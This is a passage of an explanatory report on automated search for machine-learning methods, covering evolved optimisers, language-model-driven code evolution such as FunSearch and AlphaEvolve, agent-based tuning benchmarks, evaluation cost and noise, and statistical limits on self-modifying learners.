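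Lion has at least become a standard point of reference. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) counts it among the widely adopted methods in a comparison of eleven optimisers, and *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tunes it alongside AdamW and several newer ones. One of these is Muon, a hand-designed optimiser that treats a layer's gradients as a matrix instead of handling each weight separately. In *Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026), Muon did better than AdamW at all four language model sizes tested. Evolutionary search has therefore found an optimiser that can compete with hand-designed ones but has not made them obsolete.

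A second evolutionary search also produced an optimiser that uses signs. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) presents this as independent evidence that sign-based updates work well, although the search tested its candidates for only 500 steps. Sign-based updates predate both searches. If Lion used one number in place of both 0.9 and 0.99, its sign step would be the same as that of Signum, an optimiser that researchers had already designed by hand. Evolution added the use of two different numbers, which gives the latest gradient more influence on the current step than on the running average.

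A faster optimiser could also let later searches run more trials on the same chips. But this would be a single gain, and the process would keep speeding up only if later searches found more such gains.

### Whether search will replace human design

Some researchers expect automated search to take over the design of AI entirely. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) bases this expectation on a pattern he sees in the history of machine learning. Researchers first try to program a solution by hand. When that proves too hard, they design some parts and let a machine learn how to combine them. With enough data and computation, they eventually let the machine learn everything, and this usually works better.

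Clune's main example is computer vision. Programmers at first wrote the rules for recognising objects, then designed detectors for edges and textures and trained a system to use them. From about 2012, neural networks learned the detectors too. Clune predicts that the same will happen to network architectures and learning algorithms. His proposed AI-generating algorithm would search for both and would also create its own training environments, which he considers the hardest part. He thinks this approach is more likely than hand engineering to produce general AI first, partly because engineers would otherwise have to invent dozens or hundreds of separate components and make them work together.

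The vision example is weak evidence for undirected search, because the networks learned their detectors by following gradients. Clune's argument is about learned designs, whatever method finds them. The evolved architectures, AutoML-Zero and Lion are more relevant, but people supplied much of what made each search succeed.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He observes that people directly invented every well-known learning algorithm, including convolutional networks and the main methods of reinforcement learning. His example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft. Its learning algorithm combined many techniques, and people wrote all of it except perhaps the values of some settings.

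Byrnes explains this by arguing that automated design works best for things that are quick to test and too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture a great deal of detail about what objects look like. But learning algorithms are slow to test, since each test means training a system, and they rest on a few simple principles that people can work out. If one test takes weeks or months, a search gets too little information to design anything complicated, and can only adjust some settings in an algorithm that people have already written.

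A critic objected that evolutionary search had already rediscovered temporal-difference learning, an important method in reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that the researchers had deliberately chosen a search space that contained it. The search produced only a short formula, which he estimated at about a hundred bits, and the formula was useless without thousands of lines of human-written code around it. The best AutoML-Zero program is also small, with fewer than 20 working lines, or a few hundred bits.

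AutoML-Zero still poses a harder problem for Byrnes's argument than the example he answered. Its main experiment gave the search no neural network and no gradients, and evolution assembled working versions of both. This shows that a blind search can build a learning algorithm from elementary parts. The experiment also supports his point about how much computation such a search needs. It took trillions of trials, which was feasible only because each trial took a fraction of a millisecond. Training a modern language model takes weeks, so a search that trained one for every candidate could test only a few dozen candidates per year on each cluster of processors.

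Byrnes also wrote that, as far as he knew, attempts to search for learning algorithms from scratch had not produced leading results. Lion set its ImageNet record about two years later, but the search for it started from AdamW, so it improves on a human invention and fits his description of what search does well. He still expects such searches to play some part in the development of general AI.

Other critics have pointed out that large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, using a procedure that no programmer wrote. This is an exception to the rule that people invent learning algorithms, although Byrnes doubts that this kind of learning is enough for general intelligence. It is also a success for gradient descent, which produced the procedure during ordinary training.

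So far, Byrnes's account fits the record better than Clune's. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much compute the search needs, and Clune's prediction could still come true if small tests that take little compute turn out to reliably show which learning algorithms work at full size. Lion is some evidence that they can, since the search that found it used tests more than 10,000 times smaller than the tasks on which Lion later improved results.

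## How much faster search becomes when a language model proposes the candidates

Most random changes to a program either break it or make no difference, as in the later stages of the search for Lion. Language models trained on large amounts of working code can write changes that usually run and sometimes help. Researchers have therefore begun to use them in place of random mutation in evolutionary searches over programs, a method called code evolution.

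### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used a code-evolution system, FunSearch, to improve on the best known answers to open mathematical problems. The user supplies a program that scores candidates and a simple program to start from. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. Pick two programs from an archive of past programs, favouring short ones with high scores.
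2. Put them in a prompt, with the lower-scoring one labelled version 0 and the other version 1, and add the first line of an empty version 2.
3. Have a language model write version 2.
4. Run and score the new program. Discard it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise add it to the archive.

The archive has several separate populations, or islands. From time to time, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from a copy of a good program on a surviving island. The language model's weights stay the same throughout.

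One of the problems was to find the largest possible cap set, which is a set of points in n dimensions where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and no three points lie in a line. Lines can wrap around from one edge to the opposite one. In two dimensions, the largest cap set contains four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, the search space has around 3^1,600 possibilities, or about 10^763.

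FunSearch searched for a function that assigns priorities to points, instead of searching those possibilities directly. The researchers wrote a fixed program that builds a set one point at a time, always adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The language model wrote only the priority function. Any working function gives a valid cap set, so the search could concentrate on finding larger ones. The search began with a function that gave every point the same priority and found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

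Romera-Paredes and colleagues needed about a million samples from the language model to get their results. They chose a fast model over a better one, and report that the choice made little difference as long as the model had been trained on enough code.

On a related problem, mathematicians had shown that the largest cap sets grow by a factor of at least 2.2180 with each added dimension, and FunSearch raised this figure to 2.2184. By reading the winning program, the researchers noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, and they used this symmetry to construct better solutions.

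AlphaEvolve applies the same loop to whole programs, using several language models to change an algorithm's code directly (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025), which built the system, says that the fast model Gemini Flash provides a wide range of ideas and the more powerful Gemini Pro provides more insightful ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the archive keeps the programs varied by taking account of traits such as length as well as the score.

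DAIR.AI's summary of *AlphaEvolve* lists, among the system's discoveries, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The usual shortcut, which applies Strassen's 1969 method twice, takes 49. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google had used some of the system's algorithms in its infrastructure.

### Knowledge and feedback

These systems select programs by scores and simple traits, without any account of why a program works, so selection is as blind as in AutoML-Zero. But the language model draws on its training when it proposes candidates, so code evolution is not strictly undirected search. For example, the model can suggest a symmetrical function because symmetry has helped in the mathematics it learned from.

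A language model's proposals can benefit from what it learned in training and from feedback, which consists of the past programs and scores in its prompt. Researchers can remove the feedback by making the same request many times and keeping the best answer. This is still random search, with independent trials but a better source of candidates. Good candidates may be far more common, but the chance that the nth trial beats all earlier ones is still at most 1/n.

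Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, used this approach to find out how much the evolutionary part contributes. They chose nine mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve had improved the best known result, and compared three methods:

- ShinkaEvolve is an open-source code-evolution system that Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, developed with the company Sakana AI.
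- Independent sampling asks the model for many programs separately and keeps the best.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs at a time. Each new request includes three programs from the previous batch with their scores, picked at random from those that ran. After ten batches it starts again.

All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same plain instructions and a budget of $20 per problem, which paid for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve. The table shows six of the problems. It includes AlphaEvolve's results only for reference, because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

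| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
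| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both counts include two problems on which all three methods tied. With only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, the results do not establish which method is best, but they show no clear benefit from choosing programs by score. The two sampling methods finished in one to three hours, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run more trials at once.

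The researchers probably did not set ShinkaEvolve up to perform badly. Risi works at Sakana AI, which built it, and its lead developer helped with the runs. The team also adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults did worse.

Selection saved an enormous number of trials in the bit-string problems but adds surprisingly little here, probably because many of these programs run a search of their own. A circle-packing program, for example, can spend up to five minutes adjusting the circles' positions with a standard numerical optimiser. The optimiser makes the gradual improvements that selection would otherwise have to accumulate over many generations.

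The spheres problem is an exception, because none of the three methods came close to the earlier record of 592. Gideoni and colleagues explain that language models tend to write out the spheres' positions directly in their first answer instead of extending a known construction.

The simple methods also did well in other fields. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems from programming contests when each method could generate 50 programs. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a specialised system, on six, but independent sampling beat it on only two. Selecting programs by score was not essential in these competitions, but the researchers had to let the model see its error messages and correct its code because programs almost never ran at the first attempt.

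Other evidence suggests that the design of the search can matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system on six of nine problems with equal budgets. However, developers may tune their own system better than its rivals, as with new optimisers.

### Hints and better formulations

Gideoni and colleagues also tested how much ShinkaEvolve depends on its instructions. Its standard prompt for packing circles includes the best known total and advice such as to put circles in the corners and use a particular numerical optimiser. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best published packing in all three runs. With plain instructions, it did so in one of three.

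Six runs are too few to be sure of the effect. Even if the hints made no difference, both failures would fall among the runs without hints one time in five. The same hints slightly worsened the results of the other two methods, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. The researchers suspect that the hints correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make.

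Changing the problem itself had a much clearer effect. The uncertainty inequality concerns how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform (its breakdown into frequencies) can both stop being negative. Any suitable function gives a bound, and smaller bounds are better. Mathematicians had built a function from four terms and obtained a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve and the three methods in the comparison adjusted the weights of those terms and reached 0.3521.

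Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. The reformulation therefore improved the bound about twenty times as much as searching within the original formulation had. Restricting a problem had the opposite effect. When circles were limited to a radius of 0.1, all three methods got a total of 2.514.

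In these cases, the person who defined the search space determined how good the answer could be, and every method found roughly the best answer available. Larger projects show the same pattern. Gideoni and colleagues note that Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and found that a good formulation, or telling the system about a relevant theorem, could determine whether it improved a bound or got stuck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

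The scoring program fixed the problem formulation in these experiments, so no method could change it. The results therefore do not show that language models are unable to reformulate problems. A system that could propose new formulations might make some of these larger gains itself, but it would also need a reliable way to check that it was still solving the original problem.

### Tuning a small language model

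Tuning is a useful contrast because statistical methods already do it well without knowledge of the field. Ferreira and colleagues ran their tuning experiment on autoresearch, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's project in which a language model agent edits the training script of a smaller model. The agent can change anything in the script, whereas the statistical methods could adjust only 14 settings.

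Random search did clearly worse than CMA-ES, the Bayesian method TPE, and Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code. Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with Opus 4.6, had the best average score, 0.9739 (lower is better). Standard deviations across runs ranged from 0.0012 to 0.0036, so CMA-ES, Opus 4.6 and TPE are too close to rank. The best run of CMA-ES alone scored 0.9741, almost the same as Centaur's average.

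These figures leave out the time that the language model took to write its proposals, and stronger models have appeared since.

Model quality mattered a great deal for editing code. Every run in the table started from a script that scored about 0.991.

| Model editing the code | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.9910 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.9814 | 12% |
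| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.9826 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |

The smallest model made no measurable progress. Another small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote code that did not work in 87% to 94% of its trials. *AlphaLab* (2026) found large differences between models on a similar task with 20-minute trials and different text. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.758, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.869, and GPT-5.2 0.970.

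When a model could only choose the 14 settings, its size made almost no difference. Centaur also worked with a small model. In about 30% of trials, Centaur shows a language model the centre, width and tilt of CMA-ES's cloud of candidates, along with the best and most recent results, and lets the model replace the next candidate. In one trial, CMA-ES had proposed batches of 61 examples. The model changed this to 64, a power of two that suits the processor, and chose a form of attention that needs less memory. The trial gave the run its best score so far.

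Ferreira and colleagues give this as evidence that the model adds knowledge CMA-ES lacks. But in the same run, 6 of the model's 88 trials (7%) produced a new best score, compared with 18 of the other 187 (10%). So the model's proposals were no more likely to succeed than CMA-ES's, although they may have helped CMA-ES by giving it results from places it would not have tried. Letting the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model propose 80% of candidates worsened Centaur's score to 0.9902, which is worse than random search.

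Later work on autoresearch used different hardware or starting scripts, so it does not repeat the comparison exactly. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of Claude Sonnet agents improved the score from 0.9948 to 0.9777. More than half of that gain came from halving the batch size, and some came from using 7 layers instead of 8. Both are among the 14 settings, so CMA-ES or TPE could have made the same changes.

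*Large Discovery Models* (2026) reports a much larger gain. Starting from 1.0069, a language model working alone stopped improving near 0.977 after about 255 trials, while the paper's system reached 0.934 on the same schedule. The paper attributes the improvement to changes in the program itself. The comparison shows only one example run of that system, but if other teams can reproduce the result, it would be good evidence that editing code can produce better results than any combination of the 14 settings.

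### Ten thousand experiments on one problem

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* analyses a longer search, in which agents based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days. The task was to recognise collisions in dashboard-camera videos. The agents chose among six pretrained networks for extracting video features, as well as other components and settings. There were 108,000 possible combinations, not counting continuous settings such as the learning rate.

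After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for random search. Random search reached only 0.975 after 100 experiments. At face value, the agents needed less than half as many experiments to reach the same score, but the comparison has serious flaws.

The paper starts counting the agents' 50 experiments after people fixed the last of four bugs. By then, the agents had run more than 7,000 experiments and could see a list of the best ones, whereas random search used no earlier results. The paper also reports 0.9245 as the project's best validation score, which is lower than every score in this comparison, so the two sets of figures cannot measure the same thing.

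The bugs also affected most of the project. One caused the system to score 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data, and another made it ignore the agents' choice of loss function. The agents had kept proposing experiments for weeks without detecting that some of their instructions had no effect. As people fixed the bugs over three days, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245.

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* argues that the agents were designing architectures and not just tuning hyperparameters, because the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores. That figure falls to 50% when each architecture contributes the same number of experiments. Neither figure measures how well the agents chose architectures.

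The most important choice was V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video, which all of the 100 best experiments used. The agents spent about ten days on networks pretrained on still images before they tried it. Random search over the six networks would try V-JEPA 2 within six experiments on average, so the useful knowledge in this case was that a video network belonged on the list.

### Rewriting the training algorithm

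*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on more open-ended work. Each task gives an agent the code of a research project and four hours on one processor to improve its training algorithm. The agent can run a quick test as often as it likes. A separate program then runs the new code from the beginning for up to 12 hours and measures the result with a test the agent could not run.

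Twenty-nine combinations of model and settings, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were each tested on ten tasks. A score of 0.1 means matching the original algorithm, and 1 means a perfect result. The average was 0.166. A perfect result may be impossible on some tasks, which would make the averages look worse than they are, but 124 of the 290 attempts (43%) did worse than the original algorithm.

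Chi and colleagues had a language model sort 263 submissions by what they changed. It classed 141 as changing only how the training ran, such as its length, its settings or which version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example by altering the loss function or the update rule. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

In one of the more successful cases, the original code trained a model by trial and error to solve puzzles, and the model solved 17% of them. Some agents instead generated puzzles, worked out the best moves and trained the model to imitate those moves, and their models solved every puzzle. Excluding this task, the two groups averaged 0.182 and 0.128.

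Stronger models were also more likely to change the learning method, so the difference does not show that such changes caused the higher scores. The benchmark has no blind search for comparison. Its agents had complete freedom to edit code and often used that freedom to adjust settings, which statistical methods can do without a language model. As agents' reasoning time increased from the lowest level to the highest, the share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

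### Fewer wasted trials, or a wider space

In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, most of Opus 4.6's advantage over random search must have come from which working candidates it proposed. A language model could also speed up a search by avoiding candidates that are bound to fail, but Opus 4.6 completed only 15% more trials per run than random search (about 287 compared with about 250). Random search ran out of memory far more often, but each of those failures took less than 30 seconds, so it had time for 568 trials per run while Opus 4.6 had time for 302.

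Avoiding failure can even hold a search back. For example, the Qwen model hardly ever ran out of memory but barely moved from its starting point. In this small, well-prepared search space, statistical methods learned enough from past scores to match the best language model.

A language model's knowledge helps more when the search covers all programs than when it covers a fixed set of options. Bergstra and Bengio found that adding options to a random search made good candidates rarer but raised the best available score. Both effects are much stronger when the search edits code, since edits can change almost anything about the algorithm but hardly any random ones would work. A good language model proposes successful edits often enough for a search of a few hundred trials to make progress, which makes the wider space usable.

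None of these experiments measures how many times faster search is when a language model proposes the candidates than when blind mutation does. Gideoni and colleagues used a language model in all three of their methods, and Ferreira and colleagues' random search could not edit code. The speed-up probably ranges from nothing when tuning a few well-chosen settings to a very large factor when writing programs that random edits would almost never produce.

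An agent can also use its knowledge to make each trial faster. One AI4AI-Bench task is to combine 72 image classifiers by averaging their weights. Testing one combination took about 190 seconds with the original code. An agent rearranged the calculation to keep all the models and test images in the processor's memory, which cut the time to 0.38 seconds and let it run 500 times as many trials in the same time. It used these trials to compare five ways of combining the models, but no submission on this task exceeded 70.1% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for the original method.

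## The cost and noise of testing each candidate

Faster tests matter most to blind search, which makes up for its lack of knowledge with extra trials.

The computation needed for one trial varies enormously across machine learning. AutoML-Zero tested up to 10,000 toy programs per second on one core. One graphics processor completes 288 five-minute training runs a day. Training a frontier language model occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months. The table compares a year of trials at each of these rates, assuming one month per frontier run. Its third column uses the 1,250 trials that the simplest evolutionary algorithm needs to find a string of 100 bits when every correct bit earns a point. The last column gives the expected number of new bests in a year of independent random trials, counting the first trial as one.

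| Trial | Trials per year | Time for 1,250 trials | New bests per year, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy program on one core | 315 billion | 0.13 seconds | 27 |
| Five-minute training run on one processor | 105,000 | 4.3 days | 12 |
| One-month frontier training run | 12 | 104 years | 3 |

The core that tests toy programs runs three million times as many trials as the processor that trains small networks in the same time. With these extra trials, random search finds only about twice as many new bests, while the evolutionary algorithm finishes three million times sooner. The same algorithm would take a century with frontier models. Practical searches therefore use a proxy task, a small, quick test that replaces the one that matters.

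### Stopping weak candidates early

Stopping candidates that start badly saves computation. Successive halving trains every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, doubles the total training of the rest, and repeats.

| Round | Candidates | Total training per candidate (minutes) | Computation added (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
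| 5 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 1 | 64 | 32 |

The whole bracket takes 256 minutes, the same as four full training runs. Training all 64 candidates to the end would take 4,096 minutes, 16 times as long.

The weakness is that half the candidates are dropped after one sixty-fourth of their training, when their scores are least useful for predicting their final results. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so an optimiser that is behind partway through can still finish ahead. Changing a single setting, such as the weight decay (the pull of the weights towards zero), can also make the loss fall faster at first and then level off too early. A common precaution is to run several brackets, some with many candidates and short first tests, others with few candidates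 and long ones. This protects slow starters but reduces the amount of compute saved.

### Sharing weights between candidates

An architecture search with shared weights builds one large network that contains every candidate, trains it by sending each batch of examples through a randomly chosen candidate, and then scores all the candidates using the shared weights. Sharing weights cut the computation for a search from thousands of processor-days to about one.

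The saving is useful only if shared weights put the candidates in roughly the right order. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, tested this on a space of 32 small language-model cells. They trained each cell separately ten times, which took about 5,000 processor-hours, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from shared weights. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

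The average over ten runs was −0.004, so ranking candidates with shared weights was no better than guessing. For image networks, tau fell from 0.441 in the smallest space to 0.195 in the largest, where candidates shared more of their weights. A tau of 0.195 means about 60% of pairs of candidates were in the right order.

Yu and colleagues then gave two search methods the true accuracies instead of the shared-weight scores. ENAS's chance of beating random search with the same budget rose from 7% to 90%, and that of NAO, which predicts how well architectures will perform, rose from 62% to 92%. The methods had been learning from scores that were mostly wrong. Bad scores do less harm to random search, which uses them only to choose the final architecture.

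Later work disagreed about how serious the problem is. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) attributed part of it to how researchers scored the candidates. Many networks rescale their signals using averages recorded during training, and with shared weights those averages come from a mixture of candidates. Recomputing them for each candidate raised the average rank correlation by 270%. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that rankings still varied widely between runs, and that the apparent winner's true rank was only between 15th and 19th. Unreliable rankings may have done little harm to Li and Talwalkar's random search, since most designs in its space were good.

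### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Even an accurate test on a small model may pick a method that does not suit a large one. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much training data as the best optimisers, including Muon, to reach the same loss at 130 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, models trained with Muon did no better on standard benchmarks than those trained with AdamW. Extrapolating from a fitted trend suggests that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

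The evolved optimiser Lion also fell further behind AdamW as language models grew, although it trailed by at most 5% on the small and medium-sized models. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* similarly reports that Lion could beat AdamW on small models trained with large batches but lost this advantage as the models grew.

An optimiser's advantage can also fade as models grow because of poor tuning. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, worked out how to adjust the learning rate as a network gets wider, so that each training step changes every layer's output by about the same amount. They also made the weight decay inversely proportional to the width. With these rules, Muon and two related optimisers kept a speed-up of nearly 1.4-fold over AdamW from 190 million to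 1.4 billion parameters, but with the wrong rules the speed-up quickly vanished.

The two studies do not fully agree. The first also used a fitted formula to adjust its settings for model size, but it checked the formula with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, so the newer optimisers may have had worse settings at that size. Small errors matter because loss falls slowly as computation increases. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated computation.

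Other methods look better as models grow, so small tests undervalue them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the earlier standard design for language models, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At the amounts of computation typical of 2017, the estimated advantage was about 77-fold. Most other improvements they tested saved less than half the computation, and the saving stayed about the same at every size.

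Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The estimates for both changes involve extrapolation, because the team's own models had at most 29 million parameters. If the estimates are right, a search that tested every change only on tiny models would have measured just a small part of the value of the most important ones. The best design can also depend on the task, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites evidence that LSTMs still beat transformers on some tasks.

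Testing changes one at a time causes a further error. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from their changes, the predicted improvement over the LSTM was 21.7-fold, but making all the changes together gave 7.9-fold.

### Choosing the luckiest candidate

A search that picks the highest score partly selects for luck. Suppose 100 candidates would each answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run, and the search tests each one on 50 questions. The average candidate gets 30 right, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The best of the 100 gets 38.4 right on average, or 77%, although it is no better than the others. With 1,000 candidates, the winner would score about 81%, but in either case the winner would average 60% on new questions.

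A candidate that wins by luck can also slow later progress. If the search keeps one that got 38 right by chance, a new candidate with a true accuracy of 65% has only about a 3% chance of beating that score.

Suppose candidates' true accuracies vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best of 100 is then about 7.5 points above average, but choosing by the score on 50 questions gains only about 3 points, because most of the winner's lead in score is luck. Past a certain point, a search gains more from better tests than from more candidates. Testing 400 candidates on 50 questions each would raise the gain to about 3.5 points, while testing the original 100 on 200 questions each would raise it to 4.9 points with the same total number of questions.

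Smaller improvements are also harder to detect. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. For the gap between two candidates to be twice its standard error, each must answer about 180 questions if their accuracies are 60% and 70%, but about 19,000 if they are 60% and 61%. If gains get smaller as a system improves, each trial therefore needs more compute, even if improvements stay just as common. This would lower the returns exponent r in the growth equation.

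### Searched scaffolds and a simple vote

Gideoni and colleagues found that luck had a large effect on searches for better scaffolds. A scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code around a language model whose weights stay fixed. In their experiment, a strong language model wrote scaffolds for a much weaker one, GPT-4.1-nano, to use on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each scaffold could call the weaker model up to ten times per problem.

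The searches scored each candidate three times on the 30 problems from 2024, then tested the winner on the 2025 problems. ShinkaEvolve evaluated about 60 scaffolds, independent sampling evaluated 50, and ADAS, an earlier system for designing scaffolds, could evaluate up to 90. For comparison, the researchers wrote a scaffold that sends the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

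All three searches produced scaffolds that did worse than this majority vote on the 2025 problems. The 2025 problems were probably harder, which would explain a drop for every method, but the searched scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% from 2024 to 2025, compared with about 5% for the vote. When retested ten times on the original 2024 problems, the searched scaffolds also scored lower than they had during the search. Independent sampling had seemed the best search method, but retesting showed no clear difference between it and ShinkaEvolve.

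Evaluating one scaffold typically costs between $1 and $10. Reducing the standard deviation of its score to half a percentage point would take more than 60 repetitions of each question, at over 20 times the usual cost. Gideoni and colleagues instead gave every scaffold a cheap test and retested only the best fifth more thoroughly. They estimate that this costs half as much as testing every scaffold thoroughly. They also chose the winner by how often one of its runs would beat a run of each rival, rather than by its average score, which a few lucky runs can raise.

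With these changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all those found by earlier searches and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which takes only a few lines to write. The experiment used one weak model and one kind of problem, so it does not show that searching for scaffolds is generally useless. Asking the same 30 questions repeatedly averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it cannot show whether a scaffold works only on those 30.

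### Self-modification and the limits of the evidence

A system that repeatedly edits itself makes many such choices from the same limited evidence. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) worked out when such a system can still learn reliably. Their standard is distribution-free PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A family of predictors meets this standard if some learner can, with high probability, perform nearly as well as the best predictor in the family, using a number of examples that does not depend on the data's distribution.

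They proved that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all predictors its edits could reach has bounded capacity. Capacity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. For example, a learner that classifies points on a line by the sign of a degree-d polynomial can fit any labels on d + 1 points, even random ones. Each higher degree fits the existing data at least as well as the last. If the learner keeps rewarding itself for raising the degree, its capacity grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

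Wang and colleagues also propose accepting an edit only if it lowers the error on separate validation data by more than 2ε + τ, where ε allows for noise and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The edit must also keep the system within a family of predictors whose capacity has a fixed limit, K. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least τ. If τ is one percentage point, a system that starts with 30% error and could reach 10% at best can therefore accept at most 20 edits.

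The rule is very cautious. The noise allowance ε is roughly √(K/n) for n validation examples, ignoring constants. With K = 100 and n = 10,000, ε is about 0.1, so the system could accept an edit only if it lowered the measured error by more than 20 percentage points.

The proofs assume that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, that training and validation data are separate, and that the error measure is bounded. The limit on capacity must be set before anyone looks at the validation data. If the system edits several of its components at once, the limit must cover everything the combined edits could reach. The system must also be unable to weaken the rule. An agent that gathers its own data in a changing environment violates the first assumption.

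Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case theory predicts. Strictly, any system with a fixed memory also meets their condition, because a program of B bits, including its stored weights, can represent at most 2^B predictors and so has a capacity of at most B. For a model with billions of weights, that limit is too high to guarantee much. The short programs that AutoML-Zero found, at a few hundred bits, are much easier to check with a modest amount of data.

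### Limits on an informed search

An engineer who understands why a design should work still has to train it to find out whether it does, and that run takes as much compute as it would in a blind search. Understanding reduces the number of runs, and it can also reduce the compute per run or make runs more informative, as when Qiu and colleagues used theory to work out how settings should change with size. Muon's uncertain advantage shows that the gains from expert designs can also fade at scale.

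Noisy scores mislead experts too, but less if they compare fewer candidates. In the example with 50 questions, the best of 100 equal candidates appears 17 percentage points better than it is, compared with about 8 points for the best of five. An expert may also doubt a surprisingly high score from a design that has no reason to work, and retest it. A blind search can repeat tests by a fixed rule, but it can't use this kind of reasoning to decide which results to doubt.

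The theorem about self-modification applies no matter how a system chooses its edits. Wang and colleagues assume a system that makes an edit only after formally proving that the edit raises the system's own measure of success. The proof covers the evidence the system already has, but the system can still lose its guarantee of doing well on new data.

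## Systems that search for a better searcher

Tests that take less compute and are more accurate speed up any search, but when people supply them, the search method stays the same. For a search to accelerate without outside help, its discoveries must make its later trials more productive. Several kinds of system do this to some degree. They differ in how much of the search they can change, from the size of a random mutation to the program that writes new candidates.

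### Mutations that adjust themselves

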